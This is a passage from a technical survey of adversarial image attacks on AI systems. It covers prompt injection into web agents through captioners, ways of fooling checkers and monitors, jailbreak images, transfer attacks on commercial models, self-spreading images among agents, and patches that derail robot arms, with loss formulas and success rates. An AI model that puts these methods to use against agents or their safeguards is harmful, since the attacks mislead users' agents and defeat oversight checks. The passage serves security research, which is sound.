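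The attacker is a seller or forum member who can change one of their own images by up to 16/256 per colour value. Every run starts on the page that contains this image, so the success rates don't account for how often agents would reach that page.

OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-4V, released in late 2023, and its successor GPT-4o secret. In the usual VisualWebArena set-up, however, a small open model called BLIP-2 first captions each image, and the main model receives these captions with the screenshot. Wu and colleagues used PGD on BLIP-2 to make it write the attacker's text as its caption. When the main model was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's text and 31% of the attacks reached their goal. With GPT-4V as the main model, 67% of the attacks reached their goal.

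One open component was thus enough to make a closed agent vulnerable to a white-box attack. When the agent had no open captioner, the attacker had to use a transfer attack, which worked less often. Attacking through the captioner was also nearly as effective as writing text directly on the page, which succeeded against GPT-4o in 40% of cases.

Later studies have reused the tasks, mostly for other purposes. *AgentVigil* (2025) used the written attacks as a baseline for its own and found that they succeeded 36% of the time, and more often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on the other models. *ShieldAgent* (2025) used both the text and the image versions to compare guardrails. Han and colleagues came closest to replicating the image attack, and again judged success by the browser's click. On VisualWebArena, with the open model CogVLM in place of GPT-4o, the captioner attack succeeded in about 9% of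 cases.

They also adapted the attack to two agents that have no captioner by targeting the main model's written reasoning. It succeeded in about 15% of cases on page layouts used during optimisation and in at most 5.5% on new ones. These low rates are due more to the weakness of the attack than to the strength of the agents, since their own method succeeded against the same agents in about 90% of cases. The later tests cover written attacks on commercial models and image attacks on open ones, so the 31% figure still applies only to GPT-4o in 2024.

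### Measuring how far an attack travels

Between the captions and the final result, the share of runs under the attacker's influence fell from 92% to 31%. To locate such losses, Wu and colleagues proposed the Agent Robustness Evaluation framework. It draws the agent as a graph, in which each part is a node and each arrow, or edge, carries one part's output to the next. Every edge $e$ receives a weight

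$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_e}\left[\text{AdvIn}(c)\right]$$

where $c$ is an output that passes along the edge and $p_e$ is the distribution of such outputs when the attack is under way. $\text{AdvIn}(c)$ measures the most damage that $c$ alone could cause. In an environment without randomness it is either 1 or 0. A caption scores 1 if a model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and an action scores 1 if it leads to that goal.

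Suppose that 80% of captions contain instructions to pursue the attacker's goal, and that the main model follows half of them. The edge from the captioner to the model has a weight of 0.8, even though fewer attacks succeed, because a model that followed all of these captions would serve the attacker 80% of the time. The edge that leaves the model has a weight of $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, since 40% of the model's actions serve the attacker. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 measures the model's own resistance to the attack.

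An edge's weight depends only on the parts before it, so developers can measure it once and reuse it when they change later parts. Wu and colleagues did this with one of their defences, which relied on captions written by GPT-4o. They already knew how often a transfer attack corrupted such captions, so they could bound the attack's success rate against the defence without testing the attack against it.

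These bounds have two limits. Each weight depends on the attack used to measure it, and a better attack could raise it, which is why Wu and colleagues describe their success rates as lower bounds on the risk. The definition also assumes that the attacker does not interfere with any later part. If a later part also reads the altered page, the final success rate can exceed the weight of an earlier edge.

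### When does a checker help?

Wu and colleagues tested two kinds of checker, each with GPT-4o and the captioner. In a reflexion agent, an evaluator reads the record of a finished attempt and decides whether the agent has done what the user asked. If not, it writes a comment and the agent tries once more. In a tree search agent, the main model proposes several actions, a value function scores where each one leads, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. The table gives the share of tasks in which the attacker achieved their goal.

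| What the attack reached | With an evaluator | With a value function |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, no checker present | 31% | 31% |
| Main model only | 25% | 26% |
| Main model and checker | 36% | 38% |
| Checker only | 8% | 8% |

When the attack did not reach the evaluator, the evaluator let through hostile first attempts in 18% of tasks instead of 31%. But each rejection made the main model process the attacked caption again, and second attempts added 7 percentage points, for a total of 25%. When the attack did reach the evaluator, it let through hostile first attempts in 21% of tasks. It also rejected some harmless attempts and wrote comments that helped the attacker, and second attempts then added 15 points, for a total of 36%.

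An attacker can also exploit the value function. Tree search makes the agent consider actions to which its main model assigns low probability, and a corrupted score can lead the agent to choose one of them. An attack on the value function alone succeeded this way in 8% of tasks, even though the main model received only clean captions.

With 200 tasks, a difference of five percentage points is about ten tasks, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Their direction is more credible because two quite different checkers produced the same pattern.

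Wu and colleagues also gave the helpful checkers an advantage that few real ones have, the caption of the unaltered image, while the main model received the attacked one. In a working agent, both would normally read the same page. A checker can be relied on to help only if the attacker cannot alter its input.

Even if an attacker can reach a checker, it may still stop attacks that weren't designed to fool it. *AdInject* (2025) placed visible, misleading adverts on web pages. A basic agent built on GPT-4o clicked on them in 93.5% of trials, compared with 76.1% for a tree search agent using the same model. This result is only weak evidence of how a checker would perform against an attacker who also prepares for it.

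### Checkers in newer designs

Several designs from 2026 make the checker independent of the agent, but an independent checker can still be attacked. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a verifier that shares no prompts or reasoning with the agent and judges fresh screenshots. This should catch an agent that wrongly reports success, but if the altered photo is still on the page, it will appear in the fresh screenshot too. An image optimised for the agent's model might not fool a verifier that uses a different model, in which case the attacker would have to optimise it for both.

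*Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) points out that an agent cannot usefully check itself, because the mistake that led to a wrong click can also distort its judgement of whether the click was safe. The paper proposes classifying the picture of the click target and the agent's stated reason separately, outside the agent. But when the target is the attacker's product photo, the attacker has supplied the picture that the classifier examines.

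An altered image can also change the output of a model that gives scores, without passing through a caption. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, attacked VLMs that rate the quality or safety of images. Their method makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to simple questions about an image and moves the image's internal features closer to those of high-scoring images. This raised the scores given by several kinds of judge. None of these judges supervised an agent, but a value function does a similar job when it scores a screenshot.

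Attackers who know the checker can often succeed even without gradients. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed agents harmless-looking pop-ups and had a language model rewrite them for up to ten rounds, using the defence's responses as feedback. One of the defences, DeAction, compares each proposed action with the user's task but also reads the current screenshot. Averaged over all the defences, about 92% of attacks succeeded, for example by getting the agent to download a file or type into a fake sign-in page. The pop-ups contained only ordinary text, and the screenshots did not show where their buttons led, so many checkers also lacked the information they needed.

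The critic in Google's Chrome browser comes much closer to meeting the condition. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes it as a separate model that approves or vetoes each action after seeing only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content. Google Cloud lists this critic among the protections of Chrome's "auto browse" feature. An altered product photo never reaches the critic, so the attacker cannot optimise the photo to fool it directly. But the planner that proposes the action has seen the page, and any text it adds to the metadata could pass the attacker's influence on to the critic. A veto also sends the planner back to try again, and such retries removed part of the clean evaluator's benefit in Wu and colleagues' tests.

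A bigger problem is that the critic may have too little information to detect an attack. Suppose the user asks for a carpet and the altered photo makes the agent choose the attacker's carpet over a better one. The action fits the request, and a short description of it may look normal. Han and colleagues tested a guard that judges the risk of each proposed action, and their attack succeeded 91.9% of the time both with and without it. Parker gives no success rates for Chrome's critic, so its effect on this kind of attack is unknown.

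*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* separates the parts more strictly. Its planner writes the whole plan, including alternatives, before any model looks at the screen. A model must still look at the screen later to find buttons and choose between the alternatives, and an attacker can mislead that model. The design checks the model's answers against the page's code or with a second VLM, but the attacker may be able to influence those too. Any checker that sees the page can be misled by it, yet a checker may need to see the page to tell a good choice from a bad one.

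### One image that spreads between agents

An agent with memory may retrieve an image long after first seeing it, so an attack can take effect much later. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) found that attacks using a single altered image in the conversation succeeded 36% to 45% of the time across four memory systems. Adding more images raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

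If agents also send each other images from memory, an attack can spread without further help from the attacker. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated this with agents built on the open model LLaVA-1.5. Each agent kept its last three question-and-answer exchanges and an album of ten images. In every round, the program paired the agents at random and made one of each pair the questioner. The questioner wrote a short plan, and a CLIP model picked the image from the questioner's album that best matched it. The questioner then sent that image with a question to its partner, which answered and added the image to its own album.

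The attacker's image had to meet three conditions. CLIP had to pick it whatever the plan was, the questioner had to write the attacker's text when shown the image, and the partner had to do the same. Gu and colleagues added up one loss for each condition and optimised the image on 512 records of ordinary chats.

They described the spread with a model borrowed from epidemiology. Let $c_t$ be the share of agents that carry the image in round $t$. A carrier that asks a question passes the image to a clean partner with probability $\beta$, and a carrier loses it in any round with probability $\gamma$. On average,

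$$c_{t+1} - c_t = c_t\left[\frac{\beta}{2}\,(1-c_t) - \gamma\right]$$

The factor of one half appears because only half of the agents answer questions in each round. A carrier writes the attacker's text with probability $\alpha$, so the share of agents that visibly misbehave is $p_t = \alpha c_t$.

If $\beta$ is greater than $2\gamma$, the share of agents carrying the image settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$, which is about 78% when $\beta = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. If $\beta$ is at most $2\gamma$, the image dies out. Gu and colleagues propose $\beta \le 2\gamma$ as the test of a provable defence, which must slow the spread or speed up recovery enough to meet this condition, but they did not have a practical defence that does so.

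At first, the number of carriers grows by up to half in each round, so the time needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Gu and colleagues treated time as continuous and calculated that a billion agents would take about 14 rounds longer than a million. Counting in whole rounds gives about 17.

Most of the simulations used 256 agents and began with the image in one agent's album. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and varied conversations, 17% of the agents had written the attacker's exact text at least once by round 8, 89% by round 16 and more than 99% by round 24. Written instructions infected no agents, whether they were in an image or in a message. The image could also make agents write a harmful function call, which a connected program would then carry out.

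The largest simulation had a million agents, nearly all of which misbehaved after 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing time, Gu and colleagues began it with the same image in 1,024 albums. By the formula above, starting from one album would have taken at least 17 more rounds.

The attack's success depended partly on how many images each agent stored and on the attacker's budget for altering the image. An agent receives an image about every second round, so an image stays in an album of ten for about 20 rounds and in an album of two for about four. When Gu and colleagues reduced the albums to two images, the share of agents writing the attacker's text in round 16 fell from 85% to 44%. Some attacks with budgets below 8/255 also failed. In the failed cases they examined, the image kept spreading but the agents stopped writing the exact text, so a monitor that checked only for misbehaviour would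 have missed many agents carrying the image. Random flips, resizing and compression did not stop an image that the attacker had prepared to withstand them with a budget of 32/255.

The attacker also knew which open models the agents ran, that they all used the same open CLIP model for retrieval, and that every chat passed on an image. Splitting the agents between LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP made them no safer, but only because the attacker had optimised the image on both models. Research on defences has kept much of this setup. *Cowpox* (2025) aims to break the link between retrieval and harmful output that drives the spread. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) mainly uses 128 agents that all run LLaVA-1.5, and acknowledges that sharing one model makes the system more vulnerable.

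How fast such an image would spread among real agents depends mostly on $\beta$, which nobody can determine from these simulations. Agents that exchange only text would not pass on the pixels, but agents that forward screenshots or share a picture library could, if the image is retrieved and still works on the next agent's model.

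## Do the attacks work on models whose weights are secret?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main commercial models secret, so an attacker has to use a transfer attack, with open models as surrogates. How often this succeeds depends largely on the attacker's aim. Recent attacks that change what a model sees, for example by making it mistake a photo of a sofa for one of a red chair, succeed against commercial models in most trials, though by a fairly loose measure of success. Attacks meant to make the model write an exact command, or answer a request it would normally refuse, transfer much less reliably.

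### Matching the features of another picture

Transfer attacks rely on the idea that different vision encoders partly agree about which pictures look alike. If several open encoders place an altered photo close to pictures of a clock tower, a secret encoder may do the same. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, describe an attack of this type called IAU-FOA. The attacker picks a source photo $x_s$ to alter and a target photo $x_{\text{tar}}$ that shows what the model should see instead. With open encoders $f_1, \dots, f_M$, the attacker solves

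$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{D}_m\big(f_m(x_s + \delta),\ f_m(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_m$ measures how far apart encoder $m$ places the two pictures. The formula contains no user request and no text for the model to write. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what the user will ask, but does need to compute a new perturbation for every photo. Jia and colleagues cite a method that aims to remove this second limit with a universal perturbation for closed models, *Make Anything Match Your Target* (2026).

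Leaving out the weights that balance the encoders, the distance has two parts:

$$\mathcal{D}_m = \big(1 - \cos(g_m,\ g_m^{\text{tar}})\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(1 - S_{ij})$$

The first part compares $g_m$ and $g_m^{\text{tar}}$, the encoder's summaries of the two whole pictures. The second part compares details. The encoder also produces features for each small patch of a picture, and the attack groups these into clusters. $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between cluster $i$ of the altered photo and cluster $j$ of the target, and $P_{ij}$ is the weight given to that pair. The weights come from optimal transport, a method for matching two sets so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Some clusters have no good match in the target, and forcing one would fit the image to the quirks of a single surrogate, so the attack gives those clusters less weight.

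At each step the attack also makes brighter, darker and recoloured copies of the altered photo and averages their gradients. This favours changes that don't depend on exact pixel values. Jia and colleagues tested each component on 100 pairs of photos and six commercial models, using three CLIP encoders and two other open models as surrogates. The full attack succeeded in 85.5% of cases on average. Success fell to 67.5% without the recoloured copies and to 69.2% without the comparison of details. But the full attack averaged 75.0% on 1,000 pairs. They had chosen its settings on the smaller set, which may have inflated the success rate there.

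They also proved that matching the clusters can move the image closer to the target on the victim model than treating all pairs of clusters equally. The proof assumes that the clusters match up in broadly the same way on the surrogate and the victim. Only the owner of a secret model could check this assumption, so the evidence that the attack transfers comes from experiments.

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested the attack on five newer commercial models with 1,000 pairs of photos and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each model described the altered photo and, separately, the target photo. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were on a scale from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

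| Model | Better of two earlier attacks | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The GPT-5.6 models would have looked far more robust than the other two if only the earlier attacks had been tested. Much of that apparent advantage came from the choice of attack, since the newer attack roughly doubled the success rate on all three. A gap remains, and it is unclear from these results whether the GPT-5.6 models are harder to fool or whether a better attack would close it.

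### How similar is similar enough?

A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because the judge's instructions describe ratings between 0.5 and 0.7 as "same subject but different perspectives or missing details" and reserve 1.0 for texts nearly identical in meaning. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) show how much the threshold matters in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their method, FRA-Attack, also matches a target photo's features, using three CLIP encoders. It focuses on fine detail in the patch features and filters the gradient to remove patterns that are probably specific to the surrogates. They measured success on 1,000 pairs of photos at four thresholds.

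| Similarity required | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

So Claude Opus 4.6 usually named the subject of the target photo, but its description rarely matched the one it would have given of the target photo itself. The 0.9 threshold in the bottom row may be too strict, because two fair descriptions of the same photo can also differ in wording and detail. Neither team reports how often a model's own descriptions of one photo would match each other at 0.9. The rates at 0.7 are probably the most informative for a seller who wants an agent to see a different product, since the judge gives that rating when the core meaning agrees.

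Yuan and colleagues also ran a check without similarity ratings. They had GPT-4o choose up to three nouns from the description of each target photo, then looked for those nouns in the description of the altered photo. On 100 pairs, at least one noun appeared in 73% of GPT-5.4's descriptions and 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's, but all of them appeared in only 20% and 28%, respectively. Like the ratings, these results show that the attack often transfers the main subject but usually loses part of the scene.

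Chance agreement explains little of the success on most models. Four older, weaker attacks scored between 0% and 2% on nearly every model in the same study. The exception was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on which the weak attacks scored 9% to 16% and FRA-Attack scored 28.0%. At a threshold of 0.9, FRA-Attack did no better than the best of the weak attacks, so some of its apparent success on Gemma is probably not due to the attack.

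The measurements seem repeatable. Both teams tested an earlier method, M-Attack-V2, and got almost the same results: 37.9% and 38.3% on GPT-5.4, and 62.9% and 63.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used different sets of surrogates, so the agreement also suggests adding surrogates doesn't help every method.

Results for one generation of models may not hold for the next. The title of the 2025 paper that introduced the original M-Attack claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Yuan and colleagues used the attack on GPT-5.4, it succeeded in only 23.4% of cases, or 55.4% with the threshold lowered to 0.3. Newer attacks then reversed much of this drop. The August results also come from particular attacks on particular models, so the same rates may not apply to later ones.

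Letting the victim model reason before it answered made little difference. With reasoning on, FRA-Attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts what the model sees before reasoning starts, so additional reasoning is based on the same false evidence. However, the models only had to describe photos, which takes little reasoning. An agent could in principle notice that a photo contradicts the product's title, but a captioning test gives it no opportunity to do so.

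The number of surrogates mattered much more for this attack. With one CLIP encoder instead of three, FRA-Attack succeeded in only 6% of cases on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash, in a test with 100 pairs. An image optimised on one encoder can depend on that encoder's peculiarities, while optimising it on several makes it more likely to use features that other encoders share.

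Transfer attacks also need larger perturbations than white-box attacks. On average across the same three commercial models, FRA-Attack succeeded in 4.0% of cases with a budget of 4/255, 28.3% with 8/255, 60.0% with 16/255 and 80.0% with 32/255. Bailey and colleagues, who had LLaVA's weights, made the model write an exact sentence in nearly every case with a budget of 4/255. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast suggests that small perturbations are much less effective when the attacker lacks the victim's gradients.

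### Why commands and refusals are harder

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues made the most extensive early attempt to find jailbreak images that transfer. They worked with more than 40 open VLMs and optimised each image so that the attacked model would give harmful and useful answers to a wide range of requests. Claude 3 Opus scored the answers.

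The images always worked on the model they were optimised on, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimised on eight models together worked on all eight, but on no model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that attack images transferred only between closely related models. In one experiment, they optimised an image on one model and tested it on others that started from the same initial weights but were trained on additional data. The image raised those models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was optimised on. In another, they optimised an image on a model after one pass through its training data and tested it on later versions of the same model. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. The attack worked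 best when they optimised the image on eight close relatives of the target, which was almost as effective as optimising it on the target itself. A company that lightly retrains an open model and keeps the new weights secret may have less protection than it expects.

Attacks did not always transfer even between closely related models. Some models in the study were trained in two stages, first the connector alone (the part that passes image features to the language model) and then the connector and language model together. Others were trained in one stage, with both parts together from the start. Images made to attack a one-stage model failed on its two-stage counterpart, although both had started with identical weights. Using all eight related models to make the images didn't help either. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way image features enter the language model is critical for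 transfer.

They also suggested that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens has roughly $10^{100}$ possibilities, while their images had

$$256^{512 \times 512 \times 3} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}$$

There are so many possible images that the optimiser can easily find one that exploits details of all the attacked models without finding a weakness they share with other models. This explanation is supported by the fact that attacking eight models together took about as many steps as attacking one.

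Feature matching also gives the attacker plenty of freedom, so freedom can't be the whole explanation. A budget of 16/255 allows up to 33 values for each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 photo, or about $10^{228{,}000}$ different images. The attack's goal probably matters as much. Many encoders have learned to recognise a clock tower, so an image whose features match a clock tower's in several encoders has a good chance of matching in another. Getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse depends on how its particular connector and language model respond to unusual features, and another pair may respond quite differently.

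Commands have the same problem. This is probably why the malicious patch that Aichberger and colleagues trained on three Llama models failed on a fourth.

### A jailbreak image that transfers better

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with UltraBreak, a universal attack that produces one image to accompany any harmful request. It needs only one surrogate, in this case Qwen2-VL-7B. The table gives average success rates on other models, as judged by a language model. UMK is an earlier attack that optimises an image together with some text.

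| Requests | Victims | No attack | UMK | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | Five open models | 40.6% | 20.0% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench | Five open models | 6.0% | 5.2% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Five open models | 35.1% | 21.8% | 58.5% |
| Mixed set | Three small commercial models | 20.0% | 14.6% | 32.3% |

UMK clearly overfitted to the surrogate. It reached 97.8% on that model with the SafeBench requests, but did worse than no attack on the other models. Cui and colleagues trace this to the usual loss for a target text, which rewards only one exact wording even though many different answers would serve the attacker. They argue that the loss therefore changes abruptly as the image changes, and that the optimiser settles on fragile solutions that work only on the surrogate.

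UltraBreak rewards words whose meaning is close to the target text. It also requires the image to be smooth and to keep working after small shifts, rotations and changes of size. Cui and colleagues tested the attack on SafeBench without each of these parts. Without the restrictions on the image, it succeeded in 89.8% of cases on the surrogate and 52.0% on four other open models. With the restrictions but the ordinary exact-wording loss, the figures were 72.4% and 55.8%. The full method scored 81.6% and 71.8%, which is 8.2 points lower on the surrogate than the version without image restrictions but 19.8 points higher on the other models. This comparison supports their explanation better than their plots of the loss, which cover only two random directions out of many thousands of dimensions.

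The restrictions also produced shapes that resemble letters. Cui and colleagues think such shapes transfer because many VLMs learn to read text in images. The method doesn't hide the pattern in an ordinary photo, so anyone who looked at the image would notice something odd.

The 32.3% success rate on commercial models is less impressive than it looks, because the models answered 20.0% of the requests without any attack. The gain was about 12 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from text, because UltraBreak also adds wording to each request that tells the model how to begin its answer. On AdvBench, this wording without the image succeeded in about a quarter of cases on four open models. The commercial models tested were GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, which are all small. In separate tests on open Qwen models, the attack generally transferred less well to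 larger models.

UltraBreak also assumes that the person typing the request wants the harmful answer. When someone attacks another person's agent, the user writes the request and the attacker can't add helpful wording to it. Rewarding similar meanings would also help less there. Many different answers can count as a successful jailbreak, but a web address with one wrong letter leads somewhere else, and the agent's parser rejects a command in the wrong form.

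### From a whole picture to part of a page

In all the captioning tests above, the model received the altered photo by itself. A web agent usually receives a screenshot in which the photo is one small item among many. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of this difference in 2024 with a transfer attack on web agents that used GPT-4o. Their "CLIP attack" uses a description in place of a target photo:

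$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\cos\big(E_x^{(i)}(x+\delta),\, E_y^{(i)}(z)\big) - \cos\big(E_x^{(i)}(x+\delta),\, E_y^{(i)}(z^-)\big)\Big]$$

Each of the $N$ CLIP models has an image encoder $E_x^{(i)}$ and a text encoder $E_y^{(i)}$, which map pictures and descriptions into the same feature space. The attack changes the photo $x$ so that its features move towards those of $z$, a description of what the attacker wants the agent to see, and away from those of $z^-$, a description of what the photo shows. To make a black phone look white, for instance, the attacker would describe a white phone in $z$ and a black phone in $z^-$.

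In a preliminary test on single pictures, this made GPT-4V write the intended description in 71% of cases. The rate fell to 46% without the second description, and to between 9% and 31% when Wu and colleagues used only one of the four CLIP models. The intended descriptions were short, such as an object with a different colour, whereas Wu and colleagues could make a captioning model write whole paragraphs of instructions when they had its weights. Without access to the weights, the attack therefore worked less often and gave them less control over what the model wrote.

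They then tried the altered photos on two kinds of agent. One used GPT-4o to caption each picture separately before choosing an action. 38% of the captions contained what the attacker wanted, and the attacker achieved the final goal in 19% of tasks. The other agent worked from the plain screenshot without separate captions, which made it harder to attack, and the attack succeeded in 10% of tasks.

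To find out why the screenshot made the attack harder, Wu and colleagues built a simpler test. They placed one altered picture and three ordinary ones on a blank background and asked the model to pick the picture that matched the attacker's description. They varied the sizes of the pictures and the whole screenshot, and in half of the conditions they included text describing the original pictures.

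| Picture size / screenshot size, in pixels | No descriptive text | With descriptive text |
|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2,048 | 29% | 13% |
| 128 / 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 2,048 | 40% | 33% |
| 256 / 512 | 55% | 38% |

The attack succeeded more often with larger pictures, and less often in every condition when truthful text appeared nearby. Text had the strongest effect on the smaller pictures, cutting success by about half. Success didn't depend only on the picture's share of the screen, since with text present, a 256-pixel picture on a large screenshot did better than a 128-pixel picture on a small one, although it filled less of the view. Wu and colleagues give no success rate for unaltered pictures, so some of the successes may be due to chance.

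A shop page normally shows a title and a price next to the photo, so the right-hand column better matches that setting. Wu and colleagues point out that mobile apps may be more exposed because pictures fill more of the screen.

Resizing and compression are probably smaller obstacles. Wu and colleagues fooled GPT-4V about equally often when they showed it a single altered picture at different resolutions. In Jia and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%.

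Paredes La Torre's web-shop experiment also suggests that how well an attack transfers to an agent depends strongly on which model the agent uses. The photos optimised on CLIP encoders worked about four times as often against LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, as against Qwen2.5-VL.

The August captioning results are therefore strong evidence that an attacker without the weights can change how a commercial model interprets a photo given to it on its own. They apply fairly directly to an agent that opens, crops or captions each picture separately, but they are only a rough guide for an agent that reads a whole screenshot. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o wrote the attacker's caption about four times as often as an agent with a plain screenshot did what the attacker wanted. Dividing the newer captioning rates by four to estimate the risk to such agents would be guesswork, because the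 attacks, models and tasks have all changed. Yuan and colleagues say that their method isn't designed for text-rich screenshots and that they tested it only on captioning.

The captioning rate isn't a strict upper limit either. An agent choosing between two similar chairs may need only a slight push, which the altered photo could give without changing the caption much. The most likely harm from a transfer attack is therefore a bad choice among plausible options, such as buying the attacker's chair. There is much weaker evidence that such an attack could make a commercial agent type a particular command.

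## What can the attacks do to robots?

A computer-use agent's parser rejects most badly formed commands, but a robot's controller carries out almost any movement the model produces, within limits on speed and force. This makes it easy for an attack to make the robot fail its task. In simulation, a single patch has made some VLA models fail every task. Making the robot do a task the attacker chose is much harder, because the attack must produce a long series of suitable movements while the camera's view keeps changing. Most published "attack success rates" for robots measure how often the robot failed its task, and only a few experiments show control over what it did instead.

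### From pixels to movement

OpenVLA, the open model that most of these studies attack, controls an arm with seven numbers per step. The first three move the gripper along the three directions of space, the next three rotate it, and the last opens or closes it. As *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains, the model divides the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and picks one, much as a language model picks a word. Each bin's probability varies smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker can compute a gradient as for text. But the usual text loss ignores the order of the bins. Neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so an attack can change the model's choice while barely changing the arm's movement.

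Other models produce continuous movements. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA, outputs the numbers directly. Another open model, π0, uses flow matching: it starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps, following a learned velocity field, until they form a short sequence of movements. An attacker can then measure distance directly, without going through bins. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, compare velocity fields at the same intermediate points. Their loss amounts to

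$$\ell(\delta) = \big\| v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o+\delta, c_{\text{src}}) - v_\theta(A^\tau, \tau, o, c_{\text{tgt}}) \big\|^2$$

where $v_\theta$ is the velocity field, $A^\tau$ the partly formed movement at time $\tau$, and $o$ the clean camera image. The altered image with the user's instruction $c_{\text{src}}$ should produce the movement that the clean image would produce with the attacker's instruction $c_{\text{tgt}}$. Neither output format hides the gradient from someone who has the weights.

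### What the attacker optimises

Wang and colleagues introduced the objectives that later studies use for comparison. One pushes each number as far as possible from its correct value. To take account of the order of the bins, they average the bin values, weighted by probability:

$$y^i_{\text{soft}} = \sum_{b} p^i_b(x+\delta)\, y_b, \qquad L_{\text{UADA}} = \sum_i \left(y^i_{\text{soft}} - y^i_{\text{adv}}\right)^2$$

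Here $p^i_b$ is the probability of bin $b$ for number $i$, $y_b$ is the bin's value, and $y^i_{\text{adv}}$ is whichever end of the range is further from the correct value. Ran and Zhao found that such averages make poor targets for clicks, because several wrong digits can average to the right one. This attack avoids that problem because the average reaches an end of the range only when the bin at that end has all the probability.

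A different objective attacks the direction of movement. If $p$ is the correct change in position and $p_{\text{adv}}$ the change under attack, the attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{UPA}} = \alpha\, \frac{p_{\text{adv}} \cdot p}{\|p_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|p\|} + \beta\, \frac{1}{\|p_{\text{adv}} - p\|_2}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. This turns the arm away from its course and increases the gap between the two movements. To steer the arm instead, the attacker picks a target bin $y^i_T$ for each number and minimises $L_{\text{TMA}} = -\sum_i \log p^i_{y_T}(x+\delta)$. The target is a fixed movement, such as "forward", and not a task. With patches optimised for these objectives, Wang and colleagues reported increases in task failure of up to 100% in simulation and 43% on a real robot.

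All three objectives need the weights of the whole model. The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), which Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, needs only the encoders. It breaks the match between the image and the instruction by maximising

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big|\cos(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{w}_j) - \cos(\mathbf{p}'_i, \mathbf{w}_j)\big|$$

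where $\mathbf{p}_i$ and $\mathbf{p}'_i$ are the features of image region $i$ without and with the patch, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ are the features of word $j$. If one region used to match the word "cup", the patch changes how well it matches. A second loss pushes each region's features away from their clean values. The attacker does not need to know what kind of arm the model controls, but has no say in how the robot fails.

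Xu and colleagues tested EDPA only in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The patch covered 5% of the image. These are the failure rates, averaged over the four sets:

| Model | No patch | Patch of random noise | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

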